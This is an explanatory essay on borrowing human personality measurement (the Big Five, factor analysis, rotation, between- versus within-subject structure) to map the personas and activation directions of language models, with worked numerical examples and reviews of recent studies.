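# Using human personality measurement to map the characters of language models

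## Background: the Big Five and the characters a language model can play

The Big Five are five broad dimensions on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN). Psychologists found them by collecting words people use to describe one another, asking volunteers to rate themselves or their acquaintances on those words, and looking for the few dimensions that account for most of the pattern in the ratings. Researchers now run versions of this procedure on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can write as a pirate, a bored clerk or a patient tutor, and a chatbot has a recognisable manner even when nobody assigns it a role. Researchers hope that a handful of measurable dimensions will describe all of these characters, much as five dimensions describe people. How reasonable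 that hope is depends a good deal on how psychologists found the human dimensions, which took about a century and several false starts.

### From the dictionary to five factors

In 1884 the English scientist Francis Galton tried to get a rough idea of how many aspects human character has by counting the words for them. He sampled index pages of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that it held about a thousand words for character, each with its own shade of meaning but sharing much of its meaning with others. The overlap turned out to be as important as the number, because overlapping words can be described with fewer dimensions.

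Galton's count rests on an assumption that psychologists now call the lexical hypothesis. Lewis Goldberg gives the standard version in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993): the differences between people that matter most when they deal with one another end up "encoded as single terms in some or all of the world's languages". If people care whether a neighbour pays debts on time, they will eventually have a word like "reliable". The hypothesis lets researchers treat the dictionary as a list of the differences worth measuring. It doesn't explain what causes those differences, and it covers only the ones that people notice and talk about.

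In 1936, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged Webster's dictionary for terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, and found 17,953. They sorted these into stable traits (sociable, aggressive), passing states (afraid, rejoicing), social judgements (worthy, irritating) and a mixed group of everything else, including physical features and talents. They classed about 4,500 terms as stable traits. The sorting was rough, and independent editors agreed on a term's category less than half the time.

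In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced a list of 4,500 trait words to 35 variables. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) points out that this discarded more than 99 percent of the words, mostly because of the computing limits of the day. Cattell then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings, and claimed to find at least a dozen. Other researchers who used his variables kept finding five. Donald Fiske found five in 1949 in self-ratings, peer ratings and staff ratings. In 1961 two US Air Force researchers, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, reanalysed eight samples and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". John Digman, who had believed in ten factors, later found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies. He also noticed that results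 matched from study to study with five factors but not with six or more.

Most of these studies used Cattell's variables, so their agreement might only reflect his choice of words. Warren Norman suspected this and compiled a fresh list of about 2,800 trait terms, expecting it to yield more dimensions. Norman never tested this, but Goldberg had students rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors, which remained stable even when he extracted more than five. A second study, with 475 common adjectives grouped into sets of close synonyms, gave nearly identical results for self-ratings and peer ratings. In 1996 Gerard Saucier and Goldberg repeated the finding with 435 highly familiar adjectives. Goldberg also published 100 marker adjectives, each clearly belonging to one factor, so that other researchers could identify the five factors without starting from a dictionary.

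The Big Five have replicated well, though on less data than their reputation might suggest. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) notes that the ratings on the 1,710 adjectives, the largest set anyone had reported, came from about 300 undergraduates in the United States and Australia.

### The five traits and how a questionnaire scores them

The definitions below follow John and colleagues. The adjectives come from an exercise in which ten judges sorted 300 common terms by trait. At least nine judges agreed on the trait for each adjective shown.

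| Trait | What it covers | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of a person's mental life | imaginative, curious, original, artistic | commonplace, shallow, narrow interests |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control that serves tasks and goals, such as planning and following rules | organized, thorough, reliable | careless, disorderly, irresponsible |
| Extraversion | An energetic approach to the social and material world | talkative, assertive, outgoing | quiet, reserved, shy |
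| Agreeableness | A cooperative orientation towards others, as against antagonism | sympathetic, kind, trusting | cold, quarrelsome, fault-finding |
| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension, as against an even temper | tense, anxious, moody | stable, calm, contented |

Openness is the least settled of the five factors. A factor analysis can only find dimensions among the words researchers include, and different choices of words have produced different versions of this factor. Tupes and Christal called it Culture, a label Goldberg traces to an accident in which Cattell replaced his variables about intellect with an intelligence test and then dropped the test. Once later researchers put the missing words back, the factor looked like intellect or imagination. Dutch researchers, whose selection rules excluded words for intellect and talent, got a fifth factor that leaned towards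 unconventionality and rebelliousness.

The placement of the axes is also partly a convention. Goldberg compares personality researchers to early mapmakers, who chose north-south and east-west axes, though any perpendicular axes would have covered the globe equally well. In personality research, for example, warmth counts as part of extraversion in Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's NEO inventories, but as part of agreeableness in the tradition that starts from trait words in the dictionary.

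An inventory is a questionnaire whose answers are combined into trait scores. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who…", and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). "Is talkative" is a forward-keyed extraversion item, so agreement raises the score. "Tends to be quiet" is reverse-keyed, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging, which turns a 2 into a 4.

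Reverse-keyed items are meant to catch people who agree with everything. Extraversion has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, so a respondent who marks 5 throughout scores (5×5 + 3×1) / 8 = 3.5 rather than 5. That is still above the midpoint of 3, even though the person has described themselves as both talkative and quiet. To correct for this, John and colleagues subtract each respondent's average answer across 16 pairs of opposite items before scoring. Longer inventories, such as the 300-item IPIP-NEO-300, divide each of the five traits into six narrower facets.

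### Six factors, or two

The main rival to the Big Five that is also based on studies of personality words is HEXACO, which Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues proposed in 2004 after reanalysing word studies from several European and Asian languages. Its six factors are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty-humility distinguishes sincere and modest people from greedy and boastful ones. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don’t Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, prefer five factors, partly because honesty-humility tends to split off from a broader agreeableness factor, which would make it part of an existing dimension rather than a new one. A separate honesty factor is still attractive for measuring chatbots.

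Evidence from other languages does not settle how many factors there are. Saucier and Goldberg's *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* compared English with 12 other languages and found that the Big Five reappear more clearly in some than in others. John and colleagues add that structures with two or three factors are often more robust than those with five. The words people use to describe the traits also change over time. Karl and Fischer asked 317 participants, mostly around 19 years old, which words they would use for people high or low on each trait, and kept 671 terms. Fewer than one in five terms overlapped with a list drawn from Goldberg's 1,710 adjectives.

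A separate line of research arrived at two dimensions by studying which traits people assume go together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to judgments of how similar traits are. This method places items on a map so that similar ones sit close together. The map had two axes, one running from socially bad to socially good and the other from intellectually bad to intellectually good. Later psychologists renamed them warmth and competence.

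The two-dimensional result reflects observers' expectations about which traits go together. Someone who believes that generous people are usually honest will place the two words together, whether or not the belief is true. The Big Five come from ratings of particular people, although observers' expectations presumably affect those ratings as well. A language model learns from what people have written about each other, so it could plausibly learn either structure or a mixture of the two.

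### How a language model comes to have characters

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Its training text contains court transcripts, love letters, forum arguments and novels, and the next line of an argument is much easier to predict with some idea of what sort of person is speaking. Training therefore teaches the network to infer character from context. A base model has no single character of its own. It continues a furious customer's complaint in the voice of that customer, and a sermon in the voice of a preacher.

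In post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations and on judgments about which of several responses is better, until a helpful, polite, well-informed character appears by default. This is the default Assistant, the character a chat model shows when nobody gives it a role. The model can still play other characters, and an instruction such as "You are a pirate" is usually enough to bring one out. A persona is any character that a model can portray, including the default Assistant. The word refers to a regularity in the text a model produces, and also in the numbers it computes to produce that text, and doesn't imply an inner life.

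The lexical hypothesis holds that the important differences between people become part of everyday language. If so, a system trained on everyday language should have learned them, which makes this training particularly interesting to personality psychologists. Cutler and Condon make this argument and point out that the training text comes from vastly more people than any survey could recruit. Most of that text, however, has nothing to do with personality.

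### Activations, directions and projections

Researchers can give a language model a personality questionnaire and study its answers, much as they would with a person. They can also read the model's internal state in more detail than any psychologist can with a human volunteer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Geng and colleagues study, an activation has 3,584 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in the same space. Much recent work assumes that a concept such as warmth corresponds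 to a direction, and that an activation lying further along it reflects more of the concept. To measure how far along a direction an activation lies, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which is called projecting the activation onto the direction.

Suppose a toy model had activations of only two numbers. Its average activation is (4, 3) when it writes as warm characters and (1, −1) when it writes as cold ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the warmth direction (0.6, 0.8). Now the model portrays a new character, and the activation is (2, 1). Its projection is

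2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

The warm average projects to 4.8 and the cold average to −0.2, so the new character, at 2.0, is a little under halfway from cold to warm. Another character with activation (6, −2) also projects to 2.0, even though its activation is not close to (2, 1). The projection keeps only the position along one direction and discards any difference at right angles to it, so researchers usually want several directions.

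A model's activations vary from one character to another along a few dimensions, which together make up its persona space. One much-studied direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from the average role-played character to the default Assistant.

### The borrowed procedure

Cutler and Condon summarize the dictionary method as choosing words, collecting ratings and reducing the data. Applying the method to language models takes five steps, including the work that follows the reduction.

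1. Sample. A psychologist needs a list of trait words and a group of people. A researcher working on models needs the words too, and must decide what stands in for the people.
2. Elicit a number for every pairing of subject and trait. With people this means ratings. With models it may mean questionnaire answers, a judge's scores for the text, or activations.
3. Factor the resulting table into a few axes.
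4. Name the axes by reading the words at either end. This takes judgment, and judges differ. One Hebrew factor gathered words such as sophisticated, sharp, knowledgeable and articulate. Some researchers would have called it Intellect, but the team that found it called it Positive Valence.
5. Validate the scores against something outside the table. For people the evidence is decent but untidy. In one early study, scores on a factor close to conscientiousness correlated 0.43 with college grades. Goldberg also describes two large reviews of personality and job performance, both published in 1991. One singled out conscientiousness as the trait most likely to predict performance in any job, while the other found the strongest relation for agreeableness.

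## Deciding what takes the place of a person

A factor analysis of human personality starts with a table. Each row is a person, each column is a trait word or questionnaire item, and each cell holds a rating. If people who score high on "talkative" usually also score high on "outgoing", those two columns correlate. A factor summarises a group of such correlations.

A factor's meaning therefore depends on what the rows represent. Psychologists rarely have to think about this, because it is clear enough what counts as one person. This is harder to decide for a language model, since a single model can play hundreds of characters and hold thousands of separate conversations. Researchers have used models, characters and conversations as the rows, and some have used no equivalent of a person at all.

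### Four ways to fill the rows

Researchers can do without people by measuring how similarly a language model treats different trait words, which gives a table of words against words. Cutler and Condon did this with 435 adjectives. A factor in such a table is a group of words that people use in similar ways. It describes the vocabulary English speakers have for one another, and the table contains no data on anyone's behaviour.

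Researchers can also have one model play many characters and give each character a row in the data. The study behind the Assistant Axis used 275 roles. A factor then describes how the model's portrayals differ from one another. If the model writes its kind characters as patient too, kindness and patience will end up on the same factor, whether or not kind people are patient.

Giving each model its own row of data comes closest to the human design. A factor is then a group of traits that vary together from model to model, presumably because the models differ in size, training data or post-training. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and correlated the scores across models.

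When the rows are separate conversations with one model, a factor describes how that model's behaviour shifts between conversations. The user's mood, the topic and the instructions probably cause these shifts. One project of this kind scored 2,500 conversations.

| Rows | Example | Sample | What a factor describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait words | Cutler and Condon | 435 adjectives | Which words people use alike |
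| Characters | The Assistant Axis study | 275 roles | How one model's portrayals differ |
| Models | Jung and colleagues | 17 models | How models differ from each other |
| Conversations | The conversation-scoring project | 2,500 conversations | How behaviour shifts between conversations |

Models are by far the scarcest of these. Jung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between models' sexism and racism scores. With a sample of 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. Even that range assumes the models are independent cases, but four are different sizes of Gemma 3 and four are different sizes of Qwen 2.5. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because they did not see how to construct a proper sample of models, or which differences between models should count as individual differences.

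### Cattell's data box

In 1946 Raymond Cattell pictured psychological data as a box whose three edges are persons, tests and occasions, which is a useful way to distinguish these designs. *Personality structure and measurement* (Revelle, 2009) explains the main ways of slicing the box. R analysis, the usual design, correlates tests across many persons. P analysis correlates tests across many occasions for one person. Q analysis correlates persons across tests, so it shows who resembles whom.

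Correlating traits across a panel of models is R analysis, and correlating them across one model's conversations is P analysis. A table of trait words doesn't fit in the box because it has neither persons nor occasions. Correlating traits across characters is R analysis if each character counts as a person. If the model counts as the person, its characters are more like conditions under which researchers observe it, and the design is closer to P analysis. Jung and colleagues treat a model as an individual, mainly because most people who give tests to models do, but they point out that researchers haven't settled whether it is an individual or a population.

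Cattell later added two more edges to the box, one for background or preceding conditions and one for observers. For a language model, the background includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and everything earlier in the conversation. The observer is whoever scores the text, which in recent work is often another language model. Two studies of the same traits in the same model can disagree because they differ in background or observer.

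### Structure between models and structure within one model

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that the structure researchers find in differences between people need not hold within any one person. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) explains the condition his argument relied on, called ergodicity. Ergodicity requires each person's data to be stationary, with no trend over time, for example, and it requires people to be homogeneous, meaning that the same process generates everyone's data. People would then be largely interchangeable, like the particles of a gas. Few psychological processes come close to meeting these requirements.

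Borsboom and Haslbeck use typing to illustrate the problem. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, because practised typists are both quicker and more accurate. But a typist who tries to go faster makes more errors. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes the same reversal for speed and accuracy in general, which often correlate positively between people and negatively within a person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* attributes such mismatches mainly to two tasks sharing a resource. People with more of the resource do better at both tasks, but a person who uses it on one task has less left for the other.

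The Big Five are dimensions along which people differ from each other, and one person's variation from day to day need not follow them. Lundh (2023) reports in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* that when Molenaar and a colleague factor-analysed each person's repeated answers to a Big Five questionnaire, they found two factors for some people and three or four for others, and the items grouped differently from person to person. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychologists who want to know about individuals usually have to analyse variation within individuals.

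The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose a researcher scores three models on warmth and candour (telling users things they would rather not hear). Each model has three conversations, one each with a cheerful, a neutral and an upset user.

| Model | Cheerful user (warmth, candour) | Neutral user | Upset user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
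| C | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |

Across the three models' averages, warmth and candour correlate at +1. Perhaps model C's developer put more work into post-training and improved both. Within each model the correlation is −1, because every model becomes warmer and less candid as the user gets more upset. Real data would be much messier, but the signs could easily differ in the same way.

A factor analysis of the model averages would put warmth and candour at the same end of one factor, which someone would probably name quality. An analysis of model B's conversations would put them at opposite ends. Both analyses are correct, but choosing which model to buy requires the correlation between models, while predicting what model B will tell a distressed user requires the correlation within model B. Pooling all nine conversations gives a correlation of +0.6, which is wrong for both purposes.

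Psychologists disagree about how much follows from this. *Statistics is not measurement* argues that differences between individuals are uninformative about changes within them, and calls it an "ergodic fallacy" to use a factor analysis of a sample to study processes inside individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck agree that the structure of differences between people can't be assumed to match the structure within a person, but they think this argument goes too far. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, even though cancer develops inside individuals. In their view, data on differences between people can still rule out theories about what happens within a person, provided someone works out precisely what each theory predicts at both levels. This seems right, and it applies equally to models. A factor found across models is a reason to look for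 the same factor within one model, but it doesn't show that the factor is there.

Language models satisfy one of Molenaar's conditions better than people do. A model's weights stay the same between conversations unless the developer changes the model, so separate conversations show no drift from practice or ageing. Homogeneity across models is harder to defend, because each model comes from its own training run. But P analysis is much easier with models than with people. Lundh describes a study of cognitive abilities in which 101 young adults performed nine tasks on 100 occasions each. A researcher can collect that many conversations with a model by leaving a script running. It would therefore be practical to factor several models' conversations separately and then compare the results, much as Revelle describes emotion researchers doing with people.

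### The list of characters shapes the components

Another problem with studies that use characters is that someone has to write the list. Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce a table with one row per character, finds the direction along which the rows differ most. Changing the list can change that direction, even if the model portrays every character exactly as before.

Suppose a model's characters differ only in warmth and competence, and each trait is either high (+1) or low (−1). A researcher picks one character of each kind: a warm expert, a cold expert, a warm bungler and a cold bungler. Among these four, the two traits don't correlate, and each accounts for half of the variation.

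Now the researcher adds eight characters from adventure stories, four cold masterminds and four lovable fools. Ten of the twelve characters are high on one trait and low on the other, and the remaining two are high on both or low on both. The correlation is therefore (2 − 10) / 12 = −0.67. The first principal component runs from mastermind to lovable fool and accounts for 83 percent of the variance. If the eight added characters had come from moral fables instead, four wise and kind and four stupid and nasty, the correlation would have been +0.67. The first component would have run from good to bad and would again have accounted for 83 percent of the variance.

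Experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest that the choice of characters has a noticeable effect. They built two tables of how closely each pair of traits goes together, one from volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters and the other from trait directions in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. To find each direction, they had the model respond as the characters volunteers had rated highest or lowest on that trait. On 220 traits where they could compare methods, the two tables correlated at 0.775 when the prompts named characters and at 0.635 when they gave only the trait.

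Much of the structure appears without any named characters, but using names in the prompts changes the result. It may also make the result look better than it should, because the human table includes ratings of the same characters.

Human samples have their own biases, as the field's reliance on undergraduates shows, but a psychologist can at least aim to represent a definite population, such as the adults of Ohio. It's hard to say what population a list of characters should represent, or whether it should contain as many accountants as pirates. Jung and colleagues similarly point out that when a study creates its sample by giving one model many personas, its conclusions about a questionnaire may depend on the personas chosen. Splitting the list at random and analysing each half would show whether the components are stable within that list, but would not reveal a bias that both halves share.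 A better check is to have someone else write a second list from different material.

### Do trait ratings reflect behaviour or the meanings of words?

In 1980 Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade raised a more basic doubt about trait ratings. Their systematic distortion hypothesis claims that when people make ratings from memory, the correlations among those ratings reflect similarities in the meanings of the words more than they reflect which behaviours occurred together. Someone who remembers a colleague as friendly may also rate her as generous because the two words seem to belong together, without remembering anything generous she did. If most ratings work like this, factor analysis recovers a structure in language that psychologists mistake for a structure in people. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe Shweder and D'Andrade as claiming that traits are largely a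 fiction.

Testing the hypothesis means comparing three tables that cover the same behaviours. The first shows how often the behaviours occurred together when observers recorded them as they happened. The second shows the correlations among ratings made from memory, and the third shows judgments of how similar the words for the behaviours are in meaning. The hypothesis predicts that the ratings from memory will resemble the judgments of meaning more closely than they resemble the records made at the time.

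Romer and Revelle reply that observing behaviour logically involves meaning, just as remembering it does. An observer who notes that someone "criticised" a colleague has already interpreted what happened, and the same remark might also count as hostile or helpful. On this view, notes taken on the spot also depend on language, so they can't serve as a neutral baseline for measuring distortion in memory. This objection weakens the inference from the three tables but does not show that the ratings are accurate.

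Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, object that the hypothesis treats different kinds of words alike. They argue that verbs for particular behaviours, such as "hit" or "interrupt", describe what a person did in a situation, unlike trait adjectives such as "aggressive", and are not subject to the effect of similar meanings. If they're right, the worry is most serious for adjectives, and the dictionary method starts from lists of adjectives. The correlations in human ratings probably have several sources, including real co-occurrence, overlapping meanings and habits of answering.

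The hypothesis is a more serious problem for language models. A table of trait words contains only relations between words, so a factor from it describes language whether or not Shweder and D'Andrade were right about people. The source of a factor is less clear when the table is of characters. The model may write kind characters as patient because its training text contains many people who were both, or because the words "kind" and "patient" appear in similar contexts.

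Geng and colleagues checked for a simple version of this problem. Over all 385 traits in the model's table, the correlation with the human table was 0.765. When they removed the pairs of traits that raters treated as near-synonyms, about a fifth of all pairs, the correlation fell only to 0.708. The model has therefore learned more than a list of synonyms. But as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the human table records impressions of fictional characters, not anyone's true dispositions. If the model reproduced people's mistaken expectations about which traits go together, the two tables would still match.

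### Six requirements for having a personality

None of this settles whether a model has anything that should be called personality. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) collect six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits and ask whether language models' answers to Big Five questionnaires meet them. They review other researchers' findings, without running new experiments, and conclude that models fully meet none of the six.

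| Characteristic | Evidence in the review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal factors: traits are latent causes inside the individual | Some studies find coherent answers; others find large changes with the format of the test | Mixed, with many researchers rejecting the claim |
| Stability over time | Repeated tests often give similar scores, but without test-retest coefficients; one study found limited stability | Inconclusive |
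| Consistency over situations | Scores change with the wording, the assigned personality and the conversation partner | Minimal support |
| Differences between individuals | Most models show a similar, socially desirable profile | Limited support |
| Relevance to behaviour | Personalities induced by prompts affect essays and risk-taking; self-reports do not consistently predict honesty or social bias | Mixed |
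| Usefulness as a descriptive summary | Some items make no sense for a model, models often refuse to answer, and their answers have a different structure from people's | Not met |

The socially desirable profile is high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness with low neuroticism, while results for extraversion vary. Zierahn and colleagues take this shared profile as strong evidence against real differences between models. They also address usefulness, citing questionnaire items such as "I am the life of the party" that are hard for a chatbot to answer sensibly either way.

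"None fully met" covers quite different situations. There is too little evidence on stability over time to judge either way, and better studies could still change that. On consistency, the review cites many studies, and nearly all reach the same conclusion. Zierahn and colleagues allow that the questionnaire scores might capture changeable patterns of behaviour that matter to users. They also suggest that models may have their own kinds of stable traits, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

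A defender of using human personality measurement on models can accept every verdict in the table and still argue that the traits belong to the character a model portrays, not to the model. When an actor plays Macbeth on Friday and a timid clerk on Saturday, the change is no reason to doubt that Macbeth is ambitious. Likewise, if a model's scores change when researchers assign it a new personality, it has changed character. A model that gave the same answers as a pirate and as a nurse would be playing at least one of them badly. A fair test of consistency would keep the character fixed and change the situation.

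This reply can also explain other rows in the table. Most models may have similar profiles because their developers trained them towards a similar default Assistant. The review's encouraging results on relevance to behaviour come mainly from personalities that researchers induced with a prompt, while the discouraging ones come from models' reports about themselves. One would expect roughly this pattern if the traits belonged to characters the models portray.

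A test by Geng and colleagues provides some direct support. They gave Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters, none of whom they had used to build the trait directions, and projected the resulting activations onto those directions. The typical correlation between the model-based profile and volunteers' ratings of the same character was 0.33, and it was positive for about 95 percent of the characters. The model was only reading the lines, so a profile close to the volunteers' ratings of Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* does not show that Qwen shares his temperament.

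But the reply can't account for changes that have nothing to do with character. When Jung and colleagues just reversed the order of the answer options on the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the same answer only 19 percent of the time. The reply also limits what we can learn by comparing models. If traits belong to characters, then giving a questionnaire to 17 models without assigning roles compares 17 default Assistants, and we learn little about the other characters those models can play.

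Even the portrayed character is ambiguous, because how a character talks can differ from what the character is like. In the dialogue test, the blunt lines of Robin Hood's companion Little John scored as cold and self-interested, though the volunteers had rated him as warm. Geng and colleagues found that all their negative correlations arose because the method had picked up the characters' way of talking, while the volunteers had rated their personalities.

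## From a table of scores to a few axes

The scores researchers collect form a table that may have hundreds of columns. Principal component analysis and factor analysis use the correlations between columns to reduce the table to a few axes. With either method, researchers must decide how many axes to keep and which way to point them. These decisions strongly affect whether the axes look like the Big Five.

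### Four adjectives and their components

Suppose raters have scored a large number of people as talkative, energetic, kind and helpful, and the scores correlate like this:

| | Talkative | Energetic | Kind | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Energetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kind | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Helpful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

A psychologist would probably see extraversion in the first two words and agreeableness in the last two.

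Calculating a correlation involves centring each column (subtracting its average) and dividing by its standard deviation. Each word's scores then have a variance of 1, so the total variance for the four words is 4.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. PCA then finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The lists of weights are the eigenvectors of the correlation table. Multiplying the table by an eigenvector gives the same list multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue, which is the variance of the corresponding weighted sum.

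One can find the eigenvectors by hand. With equal weights, (1, 1, 1, 1), each row of the table gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0, so the first eigenvalue is 2.0. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the first row gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, so the second eigenvalue is 1.2. The other two eigenvectors compare the words within a pair, such as talkative minus energetic, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The four eigenvalues add up to 4, so the first component accounts for half of the variance and the second for 30 percent.

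A loading is the correlation between a word and a component. It equals the word's weight on the component times the square root of the component's eigenvalue, once the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Here, each scaled weight is 0.5 in size. All four words load 0.5 × √2.0 = 0.71 on the first component. On the second, talkative and energetic load 0.5 × √1.2 = 0.55, while kind and helpful load −0.55.

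The first component resembles general likeability, and the second separates lively people from kind ones. Neither looks like a Big Five trait, so someone looking for extraversion and agreeableness might conclude that these data don't contain them.

### Rotating the axes

One can treat a word's two loadings as coordinates on a map. Talkative and energetic are both at (0.71, 0.55), and kind and helpful are both at (0.71, −0.55). The first axis runs halfway between the two clusters, so it doesn't describe either of them well. Turning the axes by 45 degrees brings each one close to a cluster. The new coordinates of "talkative" are

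(0.71 + 0.55) / √2 = 0.89 and (0.71 − 0.55) / √2 = 0.11.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Energetic | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Kind | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Helpful | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Share of variance | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

The rotated axes are easy to read as extraversion and agreeableness. The words haven't moved relative to each other, and the two axes still account for 80 percent of the variance because both pairs of axes span the same plane. In the unrotated solution, extraversion was split between two components. Adding their patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and halving the result gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the pattern for extraversion.

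Every angle reproduces the correlations equally well, so a researcher has to choose one on other grounds. The most common method, varimax, uses the angle that makes the squared loadings on each axis as uneven as possible. Each word then tends to load strongly on one axis and weakly on the rest, which makes the result easier to read.

Rotation has a similar effect on real ratings. Cutler and Condon reanalysed the human ratings of 435 adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had used, and compared the first five components before and after varimax rotation. Only extraversion was essentially the same in both. The first unrotated component accounted for 31.7 percent of the variance captured by the five components, but the largest rotated component accounted for only 26.8 percent, because rotation had moved some of the variance to later components. A language model's unrotated components should therefore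 not be compared directly with the Big Five, since even human ratings mostly don't produce the Big Five without rotation.

Varimax is an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles. An oblique rotation lets them correlate. In the example, an oblique rotation can put an axis through each cluster, with loadings of 0.89 for one pair of words and exactly 0 for the other. The two axes then correlate at 0.25, which accounts for the 0.2 correlations between words in different pairs. An orthogonal rotation represents those correlations as small loadings on the other pair's axis. Oblique rotation is often more realistic, because there is no particular reason why lively people should be exactly as helpful as quiet ones.

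### Components and factors

PCA describes the table without proposing any explanation of it. Factor analysis adds a model of where the scores come from:

x = Λf + e

Here x is one subject's list of scores, centred and scaled, f is the subject's positions on a few unobserved factors, and Λ is the table of loadings that connects the factors to the scores. The remainder, e, is the part of each score that is specific to that word, including measurement error. The model assumes that these remainders average zero, are uncorrelated with the factors and, most importantly, are uncorrelated with each other, so any correlation between two words must come from the factors they share.

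Two uncorrelated factors reproduce the four-adjective table if each word loads 0.76 on its own pair's factor and 0.13 on the other. The predicted correlation is 0.76² + 0.13², or about 0.6, within a pair and 2 × 0.76 × 0.13, or about 0.2, between pairs. The factors account for about 60 percent of each word's variance, which is called its communality, and the other 40 percent is specific to that word. The two components have higher loadings and would predict a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, which is too high, because they include some of the word-specific variance that factor analysis sets aside.

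The two methods often produce similar results in practice, as *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* notes, but they fail in different ways. Factor analysis goes wrong when the remainders are correlated. For example, if a questionnaire asks a model twice, in slightly different words, whether it hedges its claims, the two answers will agree more closely than a general trait of caution can explain, and the analysis may produce a separate factor just for hedging.

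PCA makes no such assumption, but it ranks components by variance, whatever its source, so the choice of characters can determine the first component. Activations also need centring, because they rarely average zero. If a researcher forgets to subtract the average across characters, the first component will mostly point from zero towards that average, and so describe what the characters have in common rather than how they differ.

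### Why the first axis often runs from good to bad

In analyses of personality, the first unrotated component often has favourable words at one end and unfavourable ones at the other. This can happen even when the correlations between words are quite weak, because the component adds up small contributions from every pair.

If p words have an average correlation of r with each other, a weighted sum that counts them all equally has a variance of 1 + (p − 1) × r. For the four adjectives, the average correlation is one third, and the formula gives 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 2.0, the first eigenvalue. The effect is much stronger with more words. Take 100 favourable trait words in five groups of 20, one for each Big Five trait, with correlations of 0.4 within groups and only 0.1 between them. The general component has an eigenvalue of

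1 + 19 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.1 = 16.6.

The general component is by far the largest, and the next four have eigenvalues of 6.6 each, although correlations within groups are four times as strong as correlations between groups. Varimax rotation replaces the general component and the next four with five components, one for each group, that each explain 8.6 percent of the variance.

Some people may really be better than average on many traits at once. But a rater who likes someone will tend to give them good marks for everything, and people describing themselves may want to look good. We can't tell from the size of the first component which of these is responsible.

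A general factor can also appear without human raters, in text and in models' descriptions of themselves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 language models rate 240 statements about their own behaviour, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language". The statements covered 12 topics, and the largest factor included statements from 11 of them. Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. A factor like this might come from generally better post-training, or from models merely learning to describe themselves flatteringly.

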